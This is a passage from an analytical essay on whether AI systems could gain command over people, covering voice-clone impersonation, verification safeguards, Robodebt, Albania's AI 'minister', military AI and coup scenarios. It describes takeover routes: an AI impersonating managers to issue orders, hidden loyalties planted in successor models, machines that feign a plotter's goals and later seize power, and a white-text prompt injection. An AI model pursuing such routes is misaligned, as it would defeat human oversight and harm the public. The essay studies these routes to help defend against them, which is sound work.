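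A second group knew that some voices were artificial and had to say which. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners were even worse at telling them apart. Their listeners called 58% of clones and 62% of real voices human in one experiment, and 70% and 72% in another. They also rated the clones as sounding slightly more dominant than real people, which could help an impostor. However, Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings, which may have taken away useful clues.

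Knowing a speaker does not seem to make people reliable at detecting a clone of that speaker's voice. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews earlier studies, many of which found accuracy between 60% and 80%. In one of these studies, researchers cloned the voice of a university professor whom the participants knew, and the participants correctly recognised the clone in only 37% of cases.

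The largest of the tests suggests that people have become more suspicious of recordings without getting much better at spotting fakes. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players of an online listening game and compared them with results from the same game in 2021. Players caught 71% of the fakes, about as many as before, but only 61% of those made by commercial services. They recognised 64% of real recordings as real, down from 73%. The players had chosen to take part and could replay each clip as often as they liked.

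Suppose a company's staff receive 1,000 calls that seem to come from senior managers, ten of which are fake, and judge voices as well as these players did. They would catch about seven of the fakes but also reject about 355 genuine calls, so only one in 50 rejected calls would be fake. A company could not keep working like that, and the staff would soon go back to believing every caller.

Recognising a voice as artificial is also different from refusing the order. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) tested voices reading the opening lines of telephone scams, and participants classified 37.5% of the clips correctly. That figure deserves little weight, because the study had only 22 participants and used standard artificial voices instead of clones of real people. But Bhatti and colleagues also cite research in which people went along with scam calls after saying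 that they were suspicious. Conversely, an employee may be sure that she is talking to her director and still refuse to do something absurd.

### Five orders in a row

A fraudster needs only one person to make one payment, but a more ambitious impostor may need several people to act in turn, such as one to issue a pass and another to unlock a room. The evidence doesn't establish a general rate of compliance with forged orders, and rates in the two nursing studies alone differ by more than 80 percentage points. If, for illustration, each person complied 60% of the time, a plan that needed five people to carry out one order each would succeed only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵).

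Approaching three people at each step helps in the same way as hiring spare workers for small jobs. All three would refuse only 6.4% of the time (0.4³), so the whole plan would work about 72% of the time.

Involving more people again increases the risk of exposure. If each person has a 2% chance of raising the alarm, the risk rises from about 10% with five people to about 26% with 15. That seems worthwhile for the impostor, but it becomes less so as the plan gets longer.

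| Plan | People approached | Every order carried out | Somebody raises the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 orders, one person for each | 5 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 orders, three people for each | 15 | 72% | 26% |
| 20 orders, three people for each | 60 | 27% | 70% |

These figures assume that people decide independently, but they will often share a reason to believe or doubt the impostor. Suppose half of all organisations are careless, with staff who comply 90% of the time, and the other half are careful, with staff who comply 30% of the time. The average is still 60%, but a five-step chain with one person approached at each step now succeeds about 30% of the time instead of 8%, because nearly everybody in a careless organisation complies. Approaching three people per step raises this to only 56%, compared with 72% before, because in a careful organisation the second and third person are likely to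 refuse for the same reason as the first.

If three clerks learn over lunch that they each received the same unusual order, all three will doubt it. But someone who sees two colleagues comply may take it as proof that the order is real, as in Granovetter's crowd. When only one person holds a post, such as town treasurer, there is no second person to approach.

One person's complaint can also protect people who never hear of it. In March 2025 an elderly home buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, on instructions that seemed to come from a title company. According to the FBI, its staff got the banks to freeze the account. The next month a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank asked the city's bank to confirm the instructions, which turned out to be false, and the city's bank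 recalled the money. The account's owner was himself the victim of a different scam, and the scammers had told him to forward $1 million to Hong Kong. The fraud thus used deceived people both to send money and to pass it on.

Complaints about a suspicious order prevent harm only if they come in time. When tens of thousands of people hear a president tell them not to vote, some will certainly complain, and many did. But the calls went out two days before the election, and any damage would have been done by the time the polls closed. An AI that could telephone 60 people in the same minute would likewise leave them no time to check with each other. Calling everyone at once works for orders that people can carry out at the same time, but not for a chain of tasks in which each person must wait for the one before to finish.

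### Checking the sender

People cannot reliably tell a real voice from a fake one by ear, so organisations have to check orders in some other way. Barnard likewise wanted every communication to be authenticated. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) argues that organisations can no longer treat a familiar voice or face on a call as genuine without further verification.

The simplest method is the call-back, in which the recipient contacts the supposed sender before acting, using a number the organisation already has on file. The assistant manager in Kentucky did roughly this, and it ended a hoax that had gone on for hours. If a call-back takes $5 worth of somebody's time and a successful fraud costs $123,000, the average in the FBI's figures, checking saves money when more than about one request in 25,000 is false. That calculation suits payments and changes to a supplier's bank details,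 but not minor requests such as one for a pallet.

Under dual approval, an order takes effect only when two people have authorised it. If each would believe a forged order 60% of the time and they judged it independently, both would believe it 36% of the time. A chain of five such orders would then succeed about 0.6% of the time, compared with 8% if one person approved each order. This reduction depends on the second person examining the order herself. If she signs whatever her colleague has signed, each forged order still succeeds 60% of the time.

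A recipient can check a signed message by calculation instead of judgement. The sender's device uses a secret key to compute a code from the text, and the recipient's device tests the code with a matching public key. The test fails if anyone has changed a word or used a different key. Unlike a voice, the code does not become easier to forge as speech software improves. The organisation still needs an accurate record of who holds each key and which orders that person may give.

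A written rule is not enough by itself. Hofling's hospital had rules against what the caller asked, and 21 nurses set them aside because a doctor seemed to be in a hurry. Calling a superior to confirm his identity takes courage, and Voigt's soldiers could hardly have asked a captain for his papers. Checking is much easier when the rule covers every payment above a certain size, because it then doesn't imply suspicion of the person who gave the order. Better still, the bank's software can block the payment until a second person approves it, so the safeguard doesn't depend on anyone's courage.

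When checks fail, organisations can sometimes undo the result. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team dealt with 3,900 incidents in which criminals had tried to steal $1.16 billion, and got banks to freeze 58% of it. The share for all frauds is probably lower, because this figure covers only cases that reached the team. Money is also unusually easy to recover. Giving a patient twice the maximum dose of a drug is harder to undo than sending a city's payment to the wrong account, so it makes sense to put the strictest checks on orders that nobody can reverse.

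### How long an impostor can keep command

Voigt posed as a captain for an afternoon, and most impostors last no longer, mainly because the person they imitate is still working. Someone posing as a finance director is exposed when the real director comes back from lunch and asks about a payment she never ordered. Even before that, her staff may notice that they have received conflicting instructions, or that she doesn't remember yesterday's conversation.

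Even without such bad luck, an impostor's cumulative risk of exposure grows with each order. At a 2% risk per contact, an impostor who gave one forged order every working day for a year would face a 99% chance that at least one recipient raised the alarm. At 0.2%, the chance would still be 39%. An impostor may become more convincing with practice, and staff may stop asking questions once the first few orders have gone smoothly. But each order adds to the records that an auditor could compare with the real director's diary.

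People who obey an impostor are obeying the position he claims to hold. Voigt's soldiers obeyed the rank of captain, and would presumably have arrested him if a real major had told them to. An AI that gives orders as the finance director loses her authority once she disowns the orders. Weber's charismatic leader could expect his followers to stand by him when the authorities denounced him, but an impostor who is found out has no followers, and the people who believed him are angry.

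A false identity lasts longer when there is no real person to contradict it. North Korea has reportedly sent thousands of people to get hired by foreign companies as remote computer workers under false pretences, and the FBI identified dozens of victim companies from complaints. Such workers can keep a job as long as they do it well enough and nobody checks their identity closely. They mostly take orders rather than give them, which attracts less attention. An AI might similarly pose as an invented human manager and get hired by a company. Staff would then be obeying the holder of a real post, which the company had filled in the mistaken belief that the manager was human. The company could end the deception by asking the manager to attend a meeting in person.

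There is therefore much better evidence that a false human identity can work for a single act or a short run of orders than that it can sustain lasting command. Even a single act can do serious harm. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes an AI-generated recording that made a Maryland high-school principal appear to utter racist and antisemitic remarks. The school system put him on leave, and he needed police protection at home because of threats to him and his family. The forgery stopped him from using his authority, though it gave no orders and did not transfer that authority to anyone. A well-timed false message could do the same to an official responsible for halting an action.

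For anything that takes a year, though, an impostor has to keep the real director from finding out, and each order makes that harder. It would be easier to get her to give the orders herself.

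## Acting through government offices and human leaders

If an AI system proposes a payment and drafts the order, and the real finance director approves it, the AI has deceived nobody. Anyone who phones her to check will hear that the order is genuine. Her staff don't have to accept a machine's right to command, because they are accepting her authority. An AI that worked through a minister or a general in this way could use far more authority than it could through anyone in a company.

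### Why officials work for a new master

Weber wrote in *Bureaucracy*, a chapter of *Economy and Society*, that anyone who knows how to gain control of a bureaucracy can easily make it work for them. Unlike a vassal, a modern official is loyal to an office, and works from its rules and files whoever is in charge. An occupying army therefore only has to replace the top officials. The rest keep working because everyone needs them to, above all the occupiers. Bismarck spent years making his fellow ministers dependent on him, but when he resigned as German chancellor, he was surprised to see them keep running their departments, unperturbed.

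Impersonal rules let a clerk decide whether an order is valid without asking who wants it or why. If an AI system drafts an order and the authorized official signs it, the order passes every check that Barnard recommended. Weber thought that each official's habit of careful obedience within his accustomed work holds a bureaucracy together. This habit does less to make officials obey an unfamiliar kind of order.

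But Weber's conqueror had an army, and Bismarck's successor had the Kaiser's appointment. An AI system needs officeholders to give it a role in government. German constitutional law, as Engel describes it, ideally requires every use of public power to be authorized by a statute and carried out by an official whose appointment can be traced through parliament to the voters.

### Australia's automated debts

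Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian scheme popularly known as Robodebt demanded money back from people who had received welfare benefits. Its software did simple arithmetic and was not AI in today's sense, but it produced demands in the name of Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, often without an official examining the case.

A person's benefit depended on what he earned in each fortnight. The tax office had only the total his employer had paid him over a longer period, often a whole year. The program divided that total by the number of fortnights and compared the average with the earnings he had reported. If the two differed, he received a request to explain. If he didn't produce payslips or bank statements, the program used the average to calculate a debt.

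Suppose a student has no work for the first half of the year and truthfully reports no earnings. She collects A$400 a fortnight in benefits for 13 fortnights, then finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$26,000 by the end of the year. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her earnings are A$1,000 a fortnight. If anyone earning that much was ineligible, she appears to owe A$5,200, although she owes nothing. To prove this, she may have to find payslips that are several years old.

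The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the department had previously investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year. With the automated system, it expected to handle 783,000 in 2016–17.

Most of the people it pursued paid something. When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, he said that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or 88%. Fewer people than that obeyed, because the department could deduct money from people's current benefits or take their tax refunds without their doing anything. Others paid because they feared debt collectors or had lost their payslips, and some presumably assumed that the government's figures were right. Many people protested, some through a campaign called #NotMyDebt. The later Royal Commission into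 the scheme heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

Some of the staff could see what was going wrong. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department in 2017 to explain how the scheme was raising false debts, but it continued for more than two years. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled in several cases that year that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal his rulings to a court, which might have settled the question for everyone, and kept sending demands to other people.

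The scheme ended after Deanna Amato, one of the people pursued for debts, sued with the help of a legal aid office. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averages alone, and about a week later it conceded in the Federal Court that her debt had no lawful basis. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that its method did not fit the law.

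Robodebt is good evidence that officials and citizens will act on a program's output when it is issued in a government office's name. But it involved deception, because the letters demanded money that people did not legally owe. The program also had no aims of its own, and ministers wanted the savings.

In *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff (2025) argue that automated systems increasingly stand between citizens and the state, and that the people affected often have no real chance to understand or contest a decision. Australians could contest their debts, but only individually, so a student who got hers cancelled did not help the next person on the list.

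### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albanian prime minister Edi Rama announced that his new cabinet would include an AI system called Diella. CP24's *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* (2025) quotes him as calling it a cabinet member "who is not present physically but has been created virtually". According to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026), a state agency built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Before the announcement, it had helped people obtain official documents through e-Albania, the government's website for public services.

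Rama said that Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption. The Greek news site Reporter noted at the time that the government did not explain how people would supervise it. In an interview quoted in Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), Rama argued that technology has no friends, accepts no coffees and fears no reprisals. Weber had written that a bureaucracy works better the more completely it excludes love and hatred from official business, and Rama was proposing to exclude human officials from awarding tenders as well.

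Diella's title implied much more authority than the law gave it. Two presidential decrees made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister but gave Diella itself no powers. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that Rama had to give up his own speaking time for Diella to address parliament, because the decree made Diella part of his responsibilities.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of the decrees, arguing that the president had created a new kind of ministry without a legal basis. On 8 October 2026 a majority of the judges rejected the request, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). The majority held that those parts of the decrees placed a duty on the prime minister and created no new powers, and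 that the members had no standing to bring a dispute between branches of the state. They also found that Diella was not an office-holder whose appointment they could review.

The full judgment, published on 9 November, describes Diella as a platform that helps officials process data on tenders faster, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) summarises the limits the court set for AI in public administration generally. A technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. Responsibility stays with the official who holds the power by law. People must supervise the system and be able to suspend it if somebody may have tampered with the data.

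Two judges dissented. They thought the court should have decided whether Diella could be a minister, and that Diella could not, because a minister has to be a human being who takes political and legal responsibility. 24-ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that they refused to treat the title as merely a matter of image. Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale “Diella”* (2026) confirms that the appointment stands for now.

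The actress Anila Bisha, whose face and voice Diella uses, had agreed to appear as the assistant on e-Albania but not as a minister. She is suing for €1 million and says that people now call her Diella and believe she is in the government. A court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but let her case continue. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that investigators are examining whether the agency that built Diella took part in rigging tenders. Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. Nobody has proved this in court, but even a tool that sorts bids fairly could not stop officials from fixing them beforehand.

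If the court is right, Diella is a minister in name only, and the case gives little evidence that anyone would obey an AI in office. A program with no title could have more power over tenders than Diella if officials awarded every contract to the bidder it ranked first.

### Leaders who ask a chatbot

Some politicians already ask chatbots for advice. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he quite often used ChatGPT and a French rival, Le Chat, for a second opinion. Nobody has shown that either chatbot changed any of his decisions.

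In 2023, Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to draft a law to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. The council passed the text unanimously, and Rosário revealed ChatGPT's role only after it had become law. Officials who applied the law were obeying the council, and ChatGPT was hardly the source of the order, since Rosário had chosen the law's purpose himself.

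An English case is more worrying, because a police chief defended a claim without knowing where it came from. In October 2025 a safety committee in Birmingham barred supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, from a match against Aston Villa. It acted on the advice of the local police, whose evidence mentioned a match against West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first denied to members of parliament that his force had used AI. In January 2026 he admitted that the imaginary match came from Microsoft's Copilot, and he retired soon afterwards. The police had other grounds for their advice, so the committee might have reached the same decision without Copilot.

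Officials override automated advice at very different rates. In Poland, a program sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Employment officers could change the result but did so in only about 0.6% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish privacy group, which cited lack of time and fear of having to justify a change. The program might also have been usually right, since the rate alone is not enough to tell how many results the officers should have changed.

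Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. In all three, participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The 1,345 civil servants in the last experiment did not do this, perhaps because a recent scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had made them wary.

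Officials sometimes catch a machine's mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a program gives a risk score to families that someone has reported a concern about. For a time, a technical fault made it display wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault. They could compare the score with what the caller had told them and with the family's records. A prime minister who asks a chatbot about a country he has never visited has less to compare its answer with.

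A leader may also fail to notice that the advice contains a moral judgement. Engel and two colleagues gave four language models three versions of a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five. All four models' answers favoured pulling a lever to divert a trolley from five people to one. When saving the five meant pushing a man off a bridge, or letting one patient die to treat five others, the answers from Anthropic's Claude were very hesitant, while those from the other three generally favoured the sacrifice. Telling the models which moral theory to follow changed the answers of Google's Gemini considerably and those of Meta's Llama hardly at all. Two health ministers who consulted different models about the same shortage of hospital beds could get opposite advice and each take it for a neutral analysis.

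### AI in the military chain of command

Soldiers have a legal duty to obey lawful orders from their superiors, which makes armies especially useful to an AI system that relies on other people's authority. The system holds no rank, so its output becomes an order only when a commander issues it. The soldier who receives the order usually can't tell how much of it was the commander's own idea.

The case for using AI in military command is that it can help one side observe, decide and act faster than the other. Thom Hawkins, who works on AI for the US Army, warns in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that commanders may cede control to AI without anyone seizing it. They defer to the system as they would to a specialist, but rarely have anyone beside them with the expertise to check it. The less time they have, the more pressure they feel to act on advice they don't understand. Inexperienced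 commanders may defer most.

Hawkins notes that the army keeps a human in the loop, meaning that a person has to approve what the system proposes, so the decision remains the commander's. He also points out that lives may be lost whether a commander accepts bad advice or rejects good advice. But the commander is unlikely to be blamed equally for the two mistakes. If soldiers die after he rejects the advice, the log will contain a warning that he ignored, whereas if they die after he accepts it, he can say that he followed the system. A commander who is thinking of his career may therefore approve advice that he privately doubts.

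In April 2024 the magazine +972 published interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and contributed nothing except a stamp of approval. The Israeli army disputed the report and said analysts had to examine every target independently. If the officer's account is accurate, a human being approved targets that the software had chosen.

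Human approval has also prevented disasters. In September 1983 Soviet computers indicated that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five, a judgement that did not depend on the computers. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could honour that agreement and still have only minutes to decide, with no information except a warning system's output.

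### Whether the public accepts AI decisions

Support for AI in government depends heavily on what role humans keep. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, 51% of Europeans supported giving some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm. But in an experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich on ways of deciding the European Union's budget, the 572 participants tended to regard an AI that decided alone as illegitimate. They thought politicians who used an AI's suggestions would follow as good a process and get as good results as politicians who decided without AI. They still considered the existing arrangement, in which politicians decide without AI, the most democratic.

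Yoan Hermstrüwer and Pascal Langenbach got a similar result in 2023 with decisions about policing, school admissions and where to settle refugees. People rated the use of a machine's predictions as fairest when humans were heavily involved in the decision, and least fair when the decision was fully automated. A token human role raised fairness ratings less than a substantial one. Explanations may also help. Engel cites a 2026 study by Arian Henning and Langenbach, on giving people reasons for public decisions, as evidence that better design can change attitudes to AI.

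So human sign-off seems to make AI decisions more acceptable. But the researchers told participants in these experiments how much the humans did. Someone who gets a letter from a tax office sees an official's name at the bottom but can't tell whether the official read the file. A government could therefore gain much of the extra acceptance by adding a signature, without adding any scrutiny. The studies also measured opinions rather than obedience, and people sometimes obey decisions they object to. Many of the hundreds of thousands of Australians who paid Robodebt demands thought the demands were unfair.

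### Taking authority back

The main objection to an AI ruling through an office is that whoever lends it authority can withdraw that authority. A minister can stop signing what the system drafts, and his officials will still obey him when he tells them to ignore the system.

The reply is that to withdraw authority, someone has to notice a problem, understand it and be able to manage without the system. Problems can be hard to notice. Engel describes how an applicant could hide an instruction to a language model in white type on a white page. The model would process the instruction without the supervising official seeing it, and the office would decide in the applicant's favour under its own name. The applicant would in effect control that small part of the bureaucracy, and no official would know there was a reason to withdraw authority.

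Weber thought that political leaders, whether a king, a parliament or the people, were amateurs facing expert officials who kept their knowledge secret where they could. But human experts can disagree with one another, resign and talk to journalists. If ten departments rely on the same AI model, they may all get the same wrong advice, with no rival expert to expose it.

Whether a government can manage without an automated system depends on what the system does. The department planned to process 783,000 cases in one year, which would have taken Centrelink's staff 39 years at their old rate of 20,000 a year. Yet the government could drop the calculation in a week, because nobody's life depended on it. A government that had dismissed the people who knew how to assess taxes or pay pensions by hand would have to leave a faulty system running while it trained replacements.

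Depending on an AI in this way is still not the same as obeying it. Weber pointed out that slaves were indispensable to economies that ran on their labour but had hardly any power. To turn this dependence into power, the AI or the company behind it would have to exploit it, for example by threatening to stop pension payments or by slanting the advice ministers receive.

Robodebt suggests that the reply overlooks leaders' reasons for keeping a system running. Taylor noticed the false debts, Carney and the government's own lawyers understood the legal problem, and the department could manage well without the scheme. It continued because the people with the power to stop it had reasons not to. An AI that kept a president popular, or helped him win elections, might never need to resist being switched off. Amato's case matters because a court could act without waiting for the leaders to change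 their minds.

Nguyen (2026), in *Who May Command?*, argues that a person really commands an AI only if he knows what he is delegating, limits its purpose and scope, sees important changes, can step in before anything irreversible happens, and can revoke the system's authority at once. If the system can widen its own permissions or keep going after he revokes them, he is not in command, however many approvals he has given. Nguyen also admits that the logs, monitoring and off switches that keep machines under control would give enormous power to whoever held them, so he wants independent bodies to check them and no single authority to own them.

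### When the superior only signs

A minister who signs an order without reading it remains legally responsible for it, as the Albanian court insisted. But if he would have signed the opposite order just as readily, the order's real source is whoever wrote the draft.

An auditor could test whether a minister is in command or only lending his name to an AI's decisions. She could slip 20 bad recommendations into a batch of 1,000, with a safeguard so that none takes effect. Suppose two ministers each approve all 980 good recommendations, but one stops 18 of the bad ones and the other stops only two. Only the first is in command, although they approve 98.2% and 99.8% of the batch. Someone who looked only at approval rates, as in the Polish employment offices, might not see any important difference between them.

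The test would be too strict for a leader who delegates details. A general doesn't check every fuel delivery, and Rosário didn't need to write his own law to be responsible for its purpose. A leader can leave the means to an AI and still give the orders if he sets the aims himself and has some independent way of learning what happened. He no longer gives the orders when the system also suggests the aims, selects the options he sees and writes the only reports on the results. He could still refuse to sign, but he would have only the system's account to judge by.

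## Replacing the people whose obedience is needed

A leader who signs whatever an AI system drafts still needs people to carry out his orders. An AI that pays strangers or copies a director's voice also needs people to do what it asks. Consent theories describe a world in which rulers always depend on other people's obedience, because every ruler so far has needed soldiers, clerks and engine drivers. If machines could do those jobs, a ruler would no longer need anyone to obey him.

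### Galtung's objection to Sharp

Galtung argued, against Sharp, that some rulers do not depend on the people they rule. Refusing to work puts pressure on an employer who needs the work, but very little on a government that would prefer to have the land without the people who live on it. Galtung made this point in 1989 about the Palestinians, whose labour Israel could do without if it had to. During the 1990s Israel brought in many workers from countries such as Romania and Thailand and employed fewer Palestinians.

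His remedy was to work through intermediaries. People whom a ruler can ignore should try to reach others a little closer to him, who may then reach others closer still, until the appeal gets to somebody he needs. Galtung called this the great chain of nonviolence. The American civil rights movement illustrates it. Most black people in Alabama could not vote, so they had little direct influence over Congress. But in March 1965 white voters in other states saw television pictures of the police attacking marchers at Selma, and Congress passed the Voting Rights Act within five months.

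The chain works only if it ends with people whose cooperation the ruler needs. Galtung could assume that such people existed, at least among the ruler's own troops. With enough automation, a ruler might not need anyone's cooperation.

### A coup without soldiers

Somebody planning a coup today has to persuade soldiers to take part. In an old democracy, soldiers are likely to refuse, partly because they expect others to refuse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, because a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with machines that obeyed only him. Strikes would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' jobs, and he could eventually dismiss even the people who had helped him to power.

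He might not have to announce any of this. In one of the report's scenarios, an army facing a rival power hurries to buy robot soldiers and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so in some circumstances the robots carry out illegal orders. In another scenario, the head of an AI project has his systems build a hidden loyalty to him into their successors, and the army ends up using those successors. A plotter with far better hacking tools than anyone else might also take over robots the army already had. Robots would not need to make up the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest from intervening.

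In its April 2025 report, Forethought discusses AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers completely. It says this would take systems much more advanced than those that existed at the time, so the argument is about what would follow if such machines existed and armies bought them.

### Losing influence without a coup

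*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone seizing it. It argues that governments and markets serve people partly because they depend on those people. A state that depends on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to run good schools, and one that needs recruits has a reason to listen to their families. This dependence may do more than elections to keep governments responsive, though elections are easier to notice.

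About 60% of America's national income goes to pay for labour. If AI did most of the work, most of that money would go to the AI's owners, and the government would collect its taxes from them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on oil money and can be less attentive to their citizens. They also expect competition to push firms and governments to rely less on people, even if no one wants the final result. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that keeps its human staff may fear falling behind a rival.

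Some historical evidence supports the idea that rulers give people rights when they need them. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews research on why ruling elites gave other people the vote. Wars required mass armies and higher taxes, and most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars. Industry also needed educated workers, though he points out that a factory owner who supported public education would have waited decades for a benefit that went mostly to others.

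Democracy doesn't necessarily end when a government stops needing people. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it remained one after oil made its government rich. Institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, at least while people can still vote, sue and organise. But even the richest oil state has to hire people as police officers, so we can't infer from oil states how a government would behave if it needed nobody.

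### Who commands the machines

A president can use authority that people already recognise to buy an obedient robot army, and can then rule without that recognition. Nobody has to accept an AI's right to command, because the AI only has to obey the president. Even if the sceptic is right that nobody would follow an AI, people could still end up living under a ruler whom AI had made impossible to remove.

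An AI acting for itself would start without an official position. People would first have to put it in charge of weapons, factories and payrolls, though they might have their own reasons to, as in Bales's account. It would also need the other machines to obey it instead of their owners. If they were copies of the same system, they might share its aims. If they came from competing companies, it might have to persuade, pay or hack them, so finding helpers would again be difficult.

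Protection against one of these dangers can make the other worse. A rogue AI would find it hard to recruit machines that always obeyed their owner, but those machines would be ideal soldiers for a president planning a coup. Machines that refused illegal orders would be safer under his command, but people would then have to trust the machines' judgement about what was illegal. Forethought also describes a combination of the two dangers, in which AI systems that only appear to share a plotter's goals help him take power and later take it from him.

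### What machines can do for each pillar

How close rulers are to doing without people depends on the particular tasks that each pillar of support performs.

In the armed forces, machines have taken over much of the killing. Drones cause a large share of the casualties in Ukraine, and in July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots. But people still steer most of these machines, and infantry still hold the trenches. Uncrewed aircraft can also need many people on the ground. In 2011 the US Air Force estimated that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took 168 people. Small drones need far fewer people each, but an army at war has to build and launch them in enormous numbers.

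Police forces have automated surveillance much more than arrests. Software can find a face in a crowd or follow a car across a city, work that once required many informers. Arrests still require officers, who can work slowly or, like the Norwegian police under German occupation, warn the family first. Automatic enforcement removes the officer who might refuse an order, but it works best for offences that the police can punish by post, and it still needs people to repair damaged equipment. By January 2019, during the "yellow vest" protests, people had disabled about 60% of France's speed cameras, according to the interior minister.

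The civil service is easier to automate because much of its work is applying rules to records, as Australia's Robodebt software did. The tasks left to people include hearing appeals, handling unusual cases and warning ministers that a scheme is illegal, which are also the tasks that give officials the best chance to object. A ruler who didn't want objections could drop these tasks without waiting for a machine that did them well.

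Technicians are harder to replace. An electricity grid can disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second without a human decision, but a crew has to go out and repair it. A ruler with excellent software but no line workers could therefore lose the grid to one bad storm. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, crews needed nearly eleven months to restore power across the island.

Software can write the news and read it out. Xinhua, China's state news agency, introduced an artificial newsreader in 2018. Such a newsreader is unlikely to protest on its own initiative, as Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russian state television, did in March 2022 when she ran onto the set of the evening news with a sign against the war in Ukraine. But a ruler who automates the newsreader still needs an audience that believes the news, and the same technology also helps a government's opponents. After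 Venezuela's disputed election in 2024, journalists had artificial presenters read their reports so that reporters didn't have to show their faces.

Ordinary workers do so many different things that machines have replaced only some of them. Amazon announced its millionth warehouse robot in 2025, when it still employed about 1.5 million people. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost $18 an hour to run and that mass production might bring this below $1, but adds that robots would have to improve significantly to match people at every task. Strikes also still work. In October 2024, about 45,000 American dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days and won a 62% pay rise over six years. Their new contract also restricted automation.

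Machines do a lot of the watching, calculating and broadcasting that rulers need, and a growing share of the shooting. They do much less of the work that involves going somewhere unfamiliar and dealing with whatever is there, such as searching a house or repairing a cable.

### The people who keep the machines running

A ruler who automated all six pillars would still depend on the people who build, power and repair the machines. A data centre needs a steady supply of electricity, and its backup generators usually hold only a few days' fuel. Factories make the most advanced chips with machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could disable these machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan, which could leave the invader unable to make the chips even if it held the factories.

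People who build AI have already used this kind of leverage. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon after thousands of employees protested. When OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. The case fits Sharp's theory closely, because the board had the formal right to dismiss Altman but couldn't run the company without its staff.

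Refusal achieves less when somebody else will do the work, so a single supplier can stop a project only if it has something its competitors cannot provide. Other companies took over the drone project that Google left. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and within hours OpenAI announced an agreement with the department, which OpenAI said contained similar limits.

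### Whether machine subordinates would refuse

Human soldiers and officials sometimes refuse to do terrible things. If machines did too, a ruler would not have escaped his dependence on subordinates.

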